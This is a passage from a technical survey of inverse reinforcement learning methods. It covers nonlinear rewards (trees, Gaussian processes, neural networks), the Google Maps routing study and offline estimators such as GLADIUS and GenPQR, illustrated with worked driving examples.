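The simulated experts in Obstacleworld and the mountain-car problem followed the softmax model exactly, so those two tests provide little evidence of how well the methods work on people who do not. The number of trajectories needed also depends on the size of the problem and the choice of features.

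### Taking planning out of the search

Oğuz and Bray's unnested estimator extends the savings to nonlinear rewards. It starts from Hotz and Miller's equation, under which observed log-odds should equal differences in Q-values. For a given reward, the learner can calculate the gap between the two sides for every state and action. The estimator forms a modest number of randomly weighted sums of these gaps instead of checking each one, and looks for the reward that brings the sums closest to zero.

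Each sum depends on the state values only through one weighted total. That total equals the rewards multiplied by a set of discounted visit counts, just as a policy's expected return equals its occupancy measure multiplied by the reward. Because the visit counts depend on the observed policy and the transitions but not on the reward, the learner can calculate them once and then test any number of rewards with simple arithmetic. The number of sums has to be slightly larger than the number of reward parameters.

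Oğuz and Bray tested the method on a simulated grocery store that decides how much stock to order. A neural network with about 90 parameters represented the cost of holding stock, and the data contained just over a million decisions. In a version with 5,400 states, one of the optimisers they tried needed 872 seconds to prepare the visit counts and then about 20 seconds for each run. Nested fixed point and conditional choice probabilities each averaged about five days per run, even though the researchers stopped any run that reached seven days.

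For a single run, the unnested estimator was 435 to 7,575 times faster than nested fixed point and 419 to 5,669 times faster than conditional choice probabilities across all the tests. These figures apply to neural-network rewards. With a linear reward, the conditional choice probability estimator already avoids solving the model repeatedly, so the advantage should be much smaller.

The faster estimator was nearly as accurate. In a version with 540 states, the best unnested estimate explained 97.3% of the variation in the true holding cost, compared with 98.2% for nested fixed point. A second version of the estimator replaces the random weights with better ones based on a first estimate, and Oğuz and Bray prove that it is as efficient as maximum likelihood in large samples.

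A neural network can get stuck in a poor solution, whichever estimator trains it. For each of these methods, at least 80% of the runs ended with an error more than 50% above the best for the same set-up, so a researcher needs to start the search many times, which is when fast runs help most. Oğuz and Bray applied their method to laundry detergent orders at 67 stores in Shanghai and started the search from 1,000 points. Preparing the visit counts took about three and a half hours, and each run then took 1.4 minutes on average. Of the 1,000 solutions, 383 fitted almost equally well. These differed in details, but in general their estimated holding costs depended strongly on the level of demand and hardly at all on how much other stock was in the store.

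## What does a nonlinear reward gain, and what does it cost?

A neural network like the one Oğuz and Bray fitted can represent almost any reward. Most of the earlier methods consider only weighted sums of features chosen in advance. A weighted sum has few parameters and applies to any new map with the same features. However, it adds each feature's effect separately, so it cannot represent a preference that depends on a combination of features.

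### A preference that no weighted sum can express

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun) gives the example of a driver who goes as fast as possible but slows down near police. Let $f=1$ when the driver speeds and $p=1$ when a police car is nearby. Under the linear reward $w_f f+w_p p$, speeding changes the reward by $w_f$ whether or not police are nearby. An optimal driver with this reward therefore has the same preference about speeding in both situations.

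A linear reward has the same problem with a softmax driver. Suppose the driver speeds 80% of the time without police and 20% of the time near them, and the two situations are equally common. Overall, the driver speeds half the time, so the best linear fit is $w_f=0$. The fitted model matches the driver's feature expectations exactly, yet it predicts a 50% chance of speeding in both situations.

Adding the product $fp$ as a third feature solves the problem. With $\alpha=1$, the weights $w_f=\ln4\approx1.39$ and $w_{fp}\approx-2.77$ reproduce both percentages. An engineer who thinks of the right combination can therefore keep a linear method, and Levine and colleagues expect linear methods to do about as well as theirs when good features are already known. But the right combination can be hard to find, because 30 yes-or-no features have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

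A tabular reward has a separate number for every state, so it can express any of these combinations. But the learner has to learn the police rule separately at every point on the road, and the table has no numbers for a new road.

| Reward | Parameters | On a new map | Features to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | One per state or action | Does not apply | None |
| Weighted sum | One per feature | Applies | Every combination that matters |
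| Regression tree | One per leaf | Applies | Basic features |
| Gaussian process | One per inducing point, plus a few for the kernel | Applies, most reliably near the inducing points | Basic features |
| Neural network | Often thousands or more | Applies, but can be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs | Basic features or a raw map |

### Correcting the costs by regression

Maximum margin planning adjusts a list of weights. LEARCH, which Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, developed from it, adjusts the cost function itself:

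1. Compute the cost of every square on the map from its features.
2. Lower the costs of squares away from the teacher's path, which creates the margin, and find the cheapest path.
3. Label the features of each square on the planned path +1 and those of each square on the teacher's path −1.
4. Fit a regression model, such as a decision tree, that predicts these labels from the features.
5. Add a small multiple of the model's output to the logarithm of the cost, and return to step 1.

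Changing the logarithm keeps the costs positive, as planners such as A\* require.

Suppose every square starts with a cost of 1. The planner crosses five squares of steep grass, while the teacher goes around them on seven squares of flat grass. Ignoring the margin, a step of 0.2 raises the cost of steep grass to $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ and lowers that of flat grass to 0.82. The planned path now costs 6.1 and the teacher's path 5.7, so the planner switches to the teacher's path. A tree can also treat steep grass differently from a steep road. A weighted sum could do this only if someone had supplied the combination as a feature.

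Ratliff and colleagues used LEARCH for walking robots, for grasping, and for a vehicle that drove hundreds of kilometres across rough terrain. *Long-Term Motion Prediction in Traffic* (Hengel, 2020) describes a later version, Deep-LEARCH, in which a convolutional network performs step 4 by predicting from a map of obstacles where costs should rise or fall.

### Building features with trees

MMPBoost, an earlier relative of LEARCH, trains classifiers to separate the expert's path from the planned one and uses them as extra features. It has no good way to ignore irrelevant features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) reports that on a simulated highway with many such features, MMPBoost's policy drove at an average speed of 1.07, while the expert drove at 2.41.

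Levine and colleagues' method, FIRL, alternates between two steps. A quadratic program finds a reward for every state that makes the demonstrations optimal and stays as close as possible to what the current features can express. A regression tree then predicts those rewards from the basic features, and each leaf of the tree becomes a new feature. For the speeding driver, three leaves are enough: not speeding, speeding without police, and speeding near police. Levine and colleagues attribute FIRL's advantage over MMPBoost to the first step, which covers all states instead of only two paths.

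FIRL assumes that the expert is optimal, so it has to treat every mistake as a preference. In later tests with imperfect experts, it produced overly complex rewards.

### Gaussian processes

The Gaussian process method instead uses the softmax expert with soft Q-values, so it can treat some choices as mistakes. It assumes that states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. A function called the kernel defines similarity:

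$$k(x,x')=\beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j(x_j-x'_j)^2\Big).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the feature vectors of two states, $\beta$ sets how widely rewards vary, and $\lambda_j$ sets how much feature $j$ matters. For example, two states in which a car is speeding might differ only in whether police are present. If $\lambda=1$ for the police feature, their rewards have a correlation of 0.61 and can differ considerably. If $\lambda=0.01$, the correlation is 0.995 and the rewards must be almost equal. The method learns each $\lambda_j$, and so learns which features are relevant.

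It stores rewards $u$ at a limited set of feature vectors, called inducing points, and works out all other rewards from them:

$$r(x)=k(x,X_u)\,K^{-1}u,$$

where $X_u$ contains the inducing points and $K$ their kernel values with one another. With a single inducing point of reward −2 and $\beta=\lambda=1$, a state one unit away gets a reward of −1.21 and a state three units away gets −0.02. A state unlike any inducing point therefore gets a reward near zero, whatever the expert thinks of it.

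The learner chooses $u$ and the kernel settings $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{t}\big[Q^{\text{soft}}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\text{soft}}(s_t)\big]-\tfrac12u^\top K^{-1}u-\tfrac12\log|K|+\log P(\theta).$$

The sum is the log-likelihood of the expert's choices. The next term penalises rewards that vary more than the kernel allows, and the determinant term favours simpler kernels. Without a suitable prior $P(\theta)$, the objective could grow without limit as the rewards and the kernel's variance both shrink to zero.

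Inverting $K$ takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ inducing points. That is about a billion operations if all 1,024 squares of a 32×32 grid are inducing points, and a million if only 100 are. Levine and colleagues used the states in the demonstrations and some random states as inducing points. The objective can have several local maxima, and with a kernel designed for rewards with sharp boundaries, they had to restart the search from random points to get good results.

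### Passing the gradient through a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two passes of the maximum entropy method and replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The gradient for the network's weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\sum_s\big[\rho_E(s)-\rho_\theta(s)\big]\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s),$$

where $\rho_E(s)$ and $\rho_\theta(s)$ are the expert's and the model's expected visits to state $s$. In each round, the network computes a reward for every state, and the two passes give the model's visits. The learner subtracts these from the expert's visits and sends the differences back through the network by backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. A network with a single linear output reduces to the 2008 method.

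In the speeding driver example, a model whose rewards all start at zero speeds half the time. Speeding without police accounts for 0.25 of the model's choices and 0.4 of the driver's, a difference of +0.15. Speeding near police accounts for 0.25 and 0.1, a difference of −0.15. In a linear model, both differences apply to the weight on speeding and cancel out. A network's extra layer can include a hidden unit that computes $\max(0,f+p-1)$, which is 1 only when the driver speeds near police. Only the −0.15 difference applies to this unit's weight, so the weight falls.

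Networks can also represent rewards that would otherwise need an unwieldy list of combinations. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a grid of red and blue squares in which the reward is positive if exactly four squares in a 3×3 block are blue and negative if exactly five are. Each block has 512 possible colour patterns. Their network learned this rule well, while the Gaussian process struggled because blocks with similar patterns can have opposite rewards.

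With convolutional layers, the network can learn its own measures of distance from a raw map of objects, but this takes more demonstrations than supplying the distances directly. On another grid, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process even with supplied features. Wulfmeier and colleagues don't expect this to matter for robots that collect data automatically, but it does matter when people have to provide the demonstrations.

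### What the learner gives up

The maximum entropy problem is convex with a linear reward. It is not convex with a neural network, because swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves the reward unchanged, while averaging the original and swapped weights generally gives a different, worse reward. The learner may therefore stop at a poor solution, as most of Oğuz and Bray's runs did.

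The feature-matching guarantee also becomes weaker with a nonlinear reward. When the gradient reaches zero in a linear model, the learner earns as much as the expert under any weighting of the features. Ratliff and colleagues note that this condition is no longer relevant for nonlinear rewards. A fully trained network still matches the expert's average outputs from its last hidden layer, because its reward is a weighted sum of those outputs. The guarantee therefore covers weighted sums of these learned features, which may not include the expert's true reward.

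The weights of a nonlinear reward are also harder to interpret. A linear model's weights might show that a left turn is as bad as an extra half-mile, but a single weight in a neural network usually has no such meaning. A Gaussian process is somewhere in between, since $\lambda_j$ shows that a feature matters but not whether the expert likes it.

### Google Maps and its 360 million parameters

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* tests how much a bigger reward helps, using 110 million trips on a network of 200 million states. The researchers learned a reward rather than a policy partly because a reward needs only one number for each turn, while a policy table would need one for each pair of turn and destination. Google can store the rewards in a database and use an ordinary route finder to answer each request.

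Planning was the main obstacle, and the researchers reduced its cost in several ways:

- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each one in parallel.
- They merged road segments that had only one exit and split up complicated junctions, which made training 2.7 times faster.
- They started the backward pass from the value of the best route, computed with Dijkstra's algorithm. This saved time without reducing accuracy.
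- They used softmax choices only for the first few steps away from the demonstrated route, and the best route after that.

The last idea connects several classical methods. Using no softmax steps gives maximum margin planning, one step gives the softmax expert with hard Q-values, and an unlimited number gives the maximum entropy method. Ten steps gave the best routes. The researchers suggest this may be because people compare nearby alternatives carefully and only approximate the rest of the trip. Training with ten steps was also 70% faster than with maximum entropy, but the final worldwide model still took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

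They compared rewards of different sizes in nine metropolitan areas, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route:

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Car routes matched |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One number per road connection | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Network plus one number per connection | About 360 million | 50.3% |

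The published improvements of 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers are relative to the hand-tuned penalties. For cars worldwide, the share of matched routes rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. Judging by the table, a small learned reward would probably have achieved over a third of the improvement.

Most of the rest came from the separate numbers for road connections, which are in effect a tabular reward. Replacing the linear reward with a network added less than one percentage point. The size of the reward mattered more than the choice among softmax models. With the largest reward, the softmax models all matched between 49.9% and 50.3% of routes, while the margin method matched only 46.8%.

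Some of the 360 million numbers correct for mistakes in the map rather than represent drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. This improves routes in Nottingham but doesn't apply to gates elsewhere, and a newly built road would start without a correction.

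### Smaller nonlinear rewards and better checks

A nonlinear reward doesn't need a large network. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use one parameter per feature. Their reward is $-\tfrac12d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between a state's features $\phi$ and a learned point $\theta$ in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance:

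$$d=\operatorname{arcosh}\!\Big(\sqrt{1+\|\phi\|^2}\sqrt{1+\|\theta\|^2}-\phi\cdot\theta\Big).$$

This formula makes features interact. With two features and $\theta=0$, either feature alone lowers the reward by 0.39, but both together lower it by 0.66 instead of the sum, 0.78.

The form of the reward still limits which interactions it can express, and those limits depend on how the engineer defines the features. For example, no choice of $\theta$ makes the driver prefer speeding only when police are absent if $p=1$ means that police are nearby, but some choices do if $p=1$ means that no police are nearby.

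Rusu and colleagues fitted the model to the paths of visitors in a museum gallery with 13 exhibits. The model had 15 parameters and predicted the paths better than a neural network with 1,601. They used only 18 paths for training and four for testing, so this is weak evidence about larger datasets.

Two checks from the study are useful for other nonlinear rewards too. The first moved the objects on simulated grids and tested whether the learned reward still led to good decisions. The second, for the museum, varied the distances to two exhibits while holding everything else fixed, then subtracted the best additive approximation from the learned reward. Any remainder would be an interaction between the two distances, but the network showed none, although it could have represented one.

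The hyperbolic formula produces interactions by design, so finding them in the fitted reward is weak evidence that they exist in visitors' behaviour. Rusu and colleagues therefore used the paths themselves to calculate whether visitors who approached one exhibit also tended to approach another. Pairs with stronger interactions in the reward were also more strongly linked in the visitors' behaviour, even after they controlled for the distance between exhibits.

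## What can be done when the transition probabilities are unknown?

Even with a more flexible reward, most of the methods so far need a full model, meaning a table or formula for the transition probabilities. A road map can supply one, but a hospital has no comparable map of how patients respond to treatment. Without a full model, the learner may have a simulator where it can try actions and see the results, or logged transitions, which record what happened when somebody acted. Sometimes it has only the expert's demonstrations.

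### The effect of a wrong model

One option is to estimate the transition probabilities from the recordings and then apply a classical method. With 1,000 states and four actions, a complete table has four million entries, so many of the estimates will be based on very few observations, and errors in them will carry over to the inferred reward.

Suppose the learner believes that the shortcut fails 25% of the time instead of 50%. The safe road's advantage is then $(g-b)/4$ instead of $(g-b)/2$. To explain the same 80% of safe trips, the learner needs

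$$\frac{g-b}{4}=\ln4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g-b\approx5.55,$$

which is twice the correct answer of 2.77. A learner who estimated the failure rate from the driver's two shortcuts would do no better on average. If both trips had failed, the inferred difference would be 1.39, and if both had succeeded, no finite difference would explain why the driver prefers the safe road. Even with 100 observed shortcuts, the estimated failure rate could easily be 40% or 60%, which gives 3.47 or 2.31.

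The error cancels as long as the learner keeps using the same wrong model of the same road. If a toll lowers the safe road's reward by 1, goal rewards of 2.77 and 5.55 both give a prediction of 60% safe trips. The error matters once the learner gets better information. Suppose instead that a road crew announces that the repaired shortcut now reaches the goal 90% of the time. The correct reward, 2.77, then gives a prediction of 57% safe trips, while the wrong one, 5.55, gives 64%.

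A correct model can also give the wrong reward if the driver's beliefs are mistaken. A driver who thinks the shortcut fails 25% of the time and has $g-b=5.55$ behaves exactly like a well-informed driver with $g-b=2.77$. Economists usually rule this out by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They also mention a study of professional tennis in which researchers treated the reward as known, because a server wants to win the game, and inferred what servers believed about their chances.

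### Reweighting recorded trips

The maximum entropy gradient needs only the average features of the model's trajectories, which a learner can estimate from a sample. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea for problems in which demonstrations cover only a small part of a large state space. The learner chooses a baseline policy $u$, then looks for a distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's features, at least approximately, while staying as close as possible to the distribution $u$ would produce, as measured by relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The method assumes a reward linear in the features (*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, 2018).

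The solution multiplies the baseline's probability of each trajectory by $e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}$. The sample can come from any known policy $q$ that sometimes takes every action the baseline takes. The learner corrects for the difference with an importance weight:

$$\omega(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{u(a_t|s_t)}{q(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The transition probabilities appear in the probability of the trajectory under both policies, so they cancel. The estimated feature expectations for $N$ sampled trajectories are

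$$\mu(w)\approx\frac{\sum_{i=1}^N\omega(\tau_i)\,e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau_i)}\,\phi(\tau_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^N\omega(\tau_i)\,e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau_i)}}.$$

For the shortcut example, let the baseline be a driver who flips a coin, and suppose the learner has 100 recorded trips from someone known to split 80/20. On 80 trips this person took the safe road, on ten the shortcut succeeded, and on ten it ended in the ditch. Each safe trip gets a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each shortcut $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The weighted counts are 50, 25 and 25, which is what the coin-flipper would have produced on average. Matching the expert's features then requires

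$$\frac{75e^g}{25e^b}=9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g-b=\ln3\approx1.10.$$

The 2008 approximation gives the same answer, because the factor $e^{w\cdot\phi(\tau)}$ again gives more weight to successful shortcuts than to failed ones. Snoswell and colleagues showed that maximum entropy and relative entropy IRL fit into one formulation. Sampling therefore removes the need for a transition table but keeps the 2008 method's optimism about random outcomes.

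The baseline also affects the answer, because the reward describes how the expert differs from the baseline. If the baseline driver already took the safe road on 80% of trips, the features would match without reweighting, and the method would return $g=b$.

Long tasks are a further difficulty because the weights multiply. After 20 choices like the one above, a trajectory's weight can range from 0.00008 to over 90 million, so a few trajectories may determine the whole estimate. Boularias and colleagues nevertheless learned good policies from a few demonstrations in tests on simulated car racing, a gridworld and a ball-in-a-cup game. They compared their method with well-known IRL algorithms that used learned transition models.

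### Practising in a simulator

With a simulator, the learner can collect new trajectories as its reward changes. The best sampling policy would produce each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, but as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, this distribution is hard to obtain. Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a policy to approximate it. The learner repeats three steps:

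1. Collect trajectories with the current policy.
2. Weight them as above, and adjust a neural-network reward to reduce the gap between the expert's trajectories and the weighted sample.
3. Improve the policy for the new reward with a few steps of reinforcement learning.

Step 2 is a sampled version of the maximum entropy gradient. Step 3 replaces the full inner loop, since the policy does not have to become optimal before the next reward update.

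Adversarial IRL, from 2018, estimates the gradient with a classifier. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from the current policy's, and the policy learns to make this harder. According to Rawat and Rust, the classifier gives each transition the score

$$f(s,a,s')=R(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

and it estimates the probability that the transition came from the expert as $e^f/(e^f+\pi(a|s))$. Here $R$ is the learned reward and $h$ is a learned function of the state that absorbs the value of future rewards. Training raises the score of expert transitions and lowers that of the policy's own, much as the maximum entropy gradient does for rewards.

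The main guarantee is that $R$ equals the true reward up to a constant. It requires that every action have a single possible outcome and that both the true reward and $R$ depend only on the state.

The shortcut shows what can go wrong otherwise. Once the policy matches the driver, the best classifier can do no better than chance, which requires $e^f=\pi(a|s)$. The shortcut's score must therefore be $\ln0.2$ whether it ends at the goal or in the ditch. If the reward depends only on the state, the scores for these two outcomes could differ only through $h(s')$, so $h$ must be the same at the goal and the ditch. The equations for the remaining steps then give the goal and the ditch equal rewards and the middle state a reward of $\ln4\approx1.39$. This reward reproduces the driver's choices perfectly, but it would still predict an 80/20 split after a crew had made the shortcut safe.

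The guarantee is more relevant to simulated robots, whose movements are usually close to deterministic. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. A policy from generative adversarial imitation learning, a related method that does not separate the reward from the effects of the dynamics, failed completely. When retrained with the reward from adversarial IRL, the ant learned a new crawling gait. Part of the advantage may come from practising with the damaged body, which a fixed policy can't do. But practice only helps if the reward still describes the task, as it did here.

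In the worst case that Swamy and colleagues identified, practice on a task with $T$ steps and $|A|$ actions takes a number of interactions proportional to $|A|^T$, which is over a billion with two actions and 30 steps. Their method instead starts practice from the expert's states. It picks a random moment in a demonstration, puts the learner in the state the expert was in, tries a random action, and then follows the current policy to the end. The number of interactions needed to bring the error of one round of learning below $\epsilon$ then grows with $T^3|A|^2/\epsilon^2$.

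Errors can build up because the learner gets little practice in states the expert never visited, and the total loss can then grow with $T^2$ instead of $T$. Swamy and colleagues therefore also tested a mixture, in which the learner starts half of its practice runs from states the expert visited. Their approach learned faster than standard IRL on four of five simulated control tasks. In mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way, starting every run from the expert's states worked best. These methods need a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and real robots usually can't be started this way.

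Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, assume an even more convenient simulator, which can draw the next state for any state and action. They prove that about $1/\epsilon^2$ draws are enough to find a reward for which the expert is within $\epsilon$ of optimal. Their guarantee that the learned policy is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's requires about $1/\epsilon^4$ draws, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 16 times as many.

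### Estimating what follows each action

Many datasets come without a simulator, but a learner needs neither planning nor a transition table if it can estimate the expert's feature expectations after each action. These expectations, $\mu_E(s,a)$, are the expected discounted sum of features when the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual policy. Under a linear reward with weights $w$, the value of taking that action is $w\cdot\mu_E(s,a)$, and an optimal expert always picks the action with the highest value.

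In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012), Klein, Geist and colleagues present SCIRL, an algorithm that trains a classifier to predict the expert's action. The classifier scores each action by $w\cdot\mu_E(s,a)$, and its weights $w$ are the reward weights. Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal for the resulting reward. In the shortcut example, the scores are $g$ for the safe road and $(g+b)/2$ for the shortcut. The driver usually takes the safe road, so training makes $g$ greater than $b$.

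If the expert driver never takes a certain shortcut, the data contain no record of where it leads, and the learner cannot estimate $\mu_E$ for it without other data or a guess. Klein and colleagues report that, with a suitable heuristic, SCIRL can succeed using only the expert's trajectories, and they illustrate this on a driving simulator. SCIRL still returns only a reward, and Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) point out that an IRL algorithm must solve an MDP to turn its reward into a policy. They ask when this extra step is worthwhile compared with copying the expert through classification.

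Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, use the same feature expectations with a softmax expert. They adapt the conditional choice probability estimator, which normally needs transition probabilities to work out what follows each choice. Their version replaces these with the next state and action in the data, an idea from reinforcement learning called temporal-difference learning. For a single feature $\phi$, the expected total satisfies

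$$\mu_E(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_E(s',a')\,|\,s,a\big].$$

The learner approximates $\mu_E(s,a)$ by a weighted sum $\omega\cdot\psi(s,a)$ of basis functions, such as powers of a bus's mileage. If $\psi_t$ and $\phi_t$ are the values at step $t$ of the recordings, the weights are

$$\omega=\Big(\sum_t\psi_t(\psi_t-\gamma\psi_{t+1})^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_t\psi_t\,\phi_t.$$

With 50 basis functions, the learner inverts a 50×50 matrix regardless of the number of states. It estimates expected future entropy the same way, then fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood.

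If states are discrete and each state–action pair has its own basis function, the result is the same as that of the ordinary conditional choice probability estimator. The calculation therefore still uses the transition frequencies in the data, without listing them. In the shortcut example, its answer depends on how the driver's two shortcuts happened to turn out, as much as an estimated table does.

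Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that their estimator converges to the true weights as data accumulate, provided that the reward is linear in known features and the basis functions approximate the feature expectations well. For continuous states, they add a correction for first-stage errors, which lets the overall error shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ observations. Rawat and Rust, who discuss the 2025 journal version, say that maximum likelihood is more precise than this method when researchers know the form of the transition probabilities. This advantage disappears and can reverse as the transition model becomes richer.

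### Neural networks without a transition model

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, drop the linear reward. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains one neural network to predict soft Q-values and another, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the average soft value of the next state. The reward is then

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a).$$

The expert's choices determine only the differences between Q-values in each state. To determine the Q-values themselves, GLADIUS needs each state to have an anchor action, whose reward the researcher already knows. Training maximises the likelihood of the choices while penalising violations of the soft Bellman equation for the anchor actions.

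The penalty is harder to compute than it looks. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the ditch −1, and the shortcut has the correct Q-value of 0. On average the equation holds, but on each trip the value of the outcome differs from 0 by 1, so the average squared error is 1 instead of 0. A learner that minimised this quantity could lower it by treating the goal and the ditch as more alike than they are. GLADIUS subtracts the part that comes from chance:

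$$\big(\text{average error}\big)^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q)^2\big]-\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V(s')-\zeta)^2\big].$$

The second network supplies the $\zeta$ in the last term. If transitions are deterministic, that term is zero and one network is enough.

Kang and colleagues prove that training converges to the best solution. The error in the Q-values falls as $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of observations $N$ and, at best, as $1/T^{1/4}$ with the number of training steps $T$. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true Q-values and has at least as many adjustable weights as there are distinct state–action pairs at which training evaluates it, so a large dataset requires a very large network.

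*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates the two tasks that GLADIUS performs together. Its method, GenPQR, starts from the observation that $\log\pi(a|s)$ is itself a reward that explains the expert's behaviour exactly. For the driver, this reward is −0.22 for the safe road and −1.61 for the shortcut. It is only one of many that fit, so the researcher has to supply a reference policy $\nu$ and the average reward $c(s)$ that this policy would earn in each state. An anchor action is the special case in which $\nu$ always picks the same action. The method then has three steps:

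1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, which gives an estimate of $\log\pi(a|s)$.
2. Solve $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)-c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{a'}\nu(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')\,|\,s,a\big]$ by repeated regression, using the recorded next states.
3. Compute the reward $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\nu(a'|s)\,Q(s,a')+c(s)$.

Step 2 evaluates a fixed policy, so the equation is linear and contains no maximum or log-sum-exp. Any standard classifier and any standard regression method will work.

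GLADIUS and GenPQR require some rewards to be known, which is a substantial requirement. At the goal and in the ditch, the driver has nothing left to choose, so the researcher would have to supply $g$ and $b$, the numbers that the other methods infer. If the researcher set every known reward to zero, both methods would estimate that the reward for the shortcut itself is 1.39 lower than the reward for the safe road, and would then predict no change after a repair. These methods suit problems with a natural reference option in every state, such as not buying anything.

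| Method | What the learner needs besides demonstrations | Reward | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy, nested fixed point | A full model | Usually linear | Errors in the model affect the reward |
| Guided cost learning | A simulator | Neural network | Exact only for deterministic transitions |
| Adversarial IRL | A simulator | Neural network | Guarantee requires deterministic transitions and a state-only reward |
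| Relative entropy IRL | Trajectories from a known policy | Linear | Too optimistic about random outcomes |
| SCIRL | Transitions for actions the expert avoids, or a heuristic | Linear | Assumes a nearly optimal expert |
| Temporal-difference estimation | Nothing, if the expert tries every action | Linear | Requires suitable basis functions |
| GLADIUS | A known reward for one action in every state | Neural network | Wrong anchors give wrong rewards |
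| GenPQR | A known average reward in every state | Any | Sensitive to rare actions |

The last three methods can learn from demonstrations alone because a softmax expert has some chance of taking any action. Kang and colleagues note that a researcher can use the learned rewards and the same logged transitions to predict the effect of a new payment or penalty, but needs a model of the change to predict the effect of changed transitions, such as a repaired road.

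### How accurate are the offline estimators?

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus-engine problem. Maintenance cost rose in proportion to mileage, and replacing an engine cost five times as much as maintaining a new one. With 1,000 buses observed for 100 periods each, GLADIUS's reward estimates were off by 0.52% on average. Estimates from the nested fixed point algorithm, which was given the exact transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward, were off by 0.71%.

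Knowing the transitions is not necessarily a disadvantage. The average gives most weight to common situations, and 71% of the maintenance decisions in one dataset were for engines at the lowest mileage, where GLADIUS was almost exact. At a mileage of 10, which never occurred in that dataset, nested fixed point was closer to the true reward of −10, inferring −10.12 while GLADIUS inferred −9.36.

More impressively, the average error rose only to 11% when the researchers enlarged the state space by adding 100 irrelevant variables to each bus, which makes a table of transition probabilities impossible. The theory doesn't explain this success, because the network's two hidden layers had only ten units each, far too few to meet the proof's condition on the number of weights.

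*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the error in the GenPQR reward by adding the errors of the classifier and the regressions. Both errors raise the bound more when $\gamma$ is close to 1 or when the reference policy favours actions the expert rarely takes. The classifier's contribution also grows with $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the smallest probability the expert gives to any action, so the bound is larger for an expert who rarely makes mistakes. If $p$ is 1%, the factor is 10.

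In simulations, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that fits part of its model using only the transitions where the expert took the anchor action. With 40 possible actions, only about 800 transitions met that condition, and DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4. GenPQR uses all the transitions, and its error stayed below 0.5. The simulated transitions were deterministic, so this test does not show how well GenPQR handles random outcomes.

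A last experiment replaced the anchor action with a second dataset. For example, a hospital might have one set of records that lists treatments without results, and another that lists results without treatments. Neither determines the reward alone, but the second gives the average reward in each state, the quantity $c(s)$ that GenPQR needs. In a simulation with 20 actions and 5,000 trajectories of outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.21 when the two sources were combined, compared with 0.44 with an anchor action.

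## How much of the reward can the data determine?

GLADIUS and GenPQR need some rewards in advance because the expert's choices alone never determine all of them. If the expert follows the assumed model exactly and the learner has unlimited data, the learner knows the expert's policy and the transition probabilities, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward comes from the problem itself.

### Inequalities and exact differences

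An optimal driver who always takes the safe road reveals only that $g\ge b$, however many trips the learner watches. A softmax driver with $\alpha=1$ who takes it on exactly 80% of trips reveals the exact difference, $g-b=2\ln4\approx2.77$.

This answer depends on knowing that the driver cares only about where the trip ends. Suppose that driving on the shortcut may also have a cost $c$, perhaps because the road is bumpy. The driver's choices then give one equation with two unknowns:

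$$\frac{g-b}{2}+c=\ln4\approx1.39.$$

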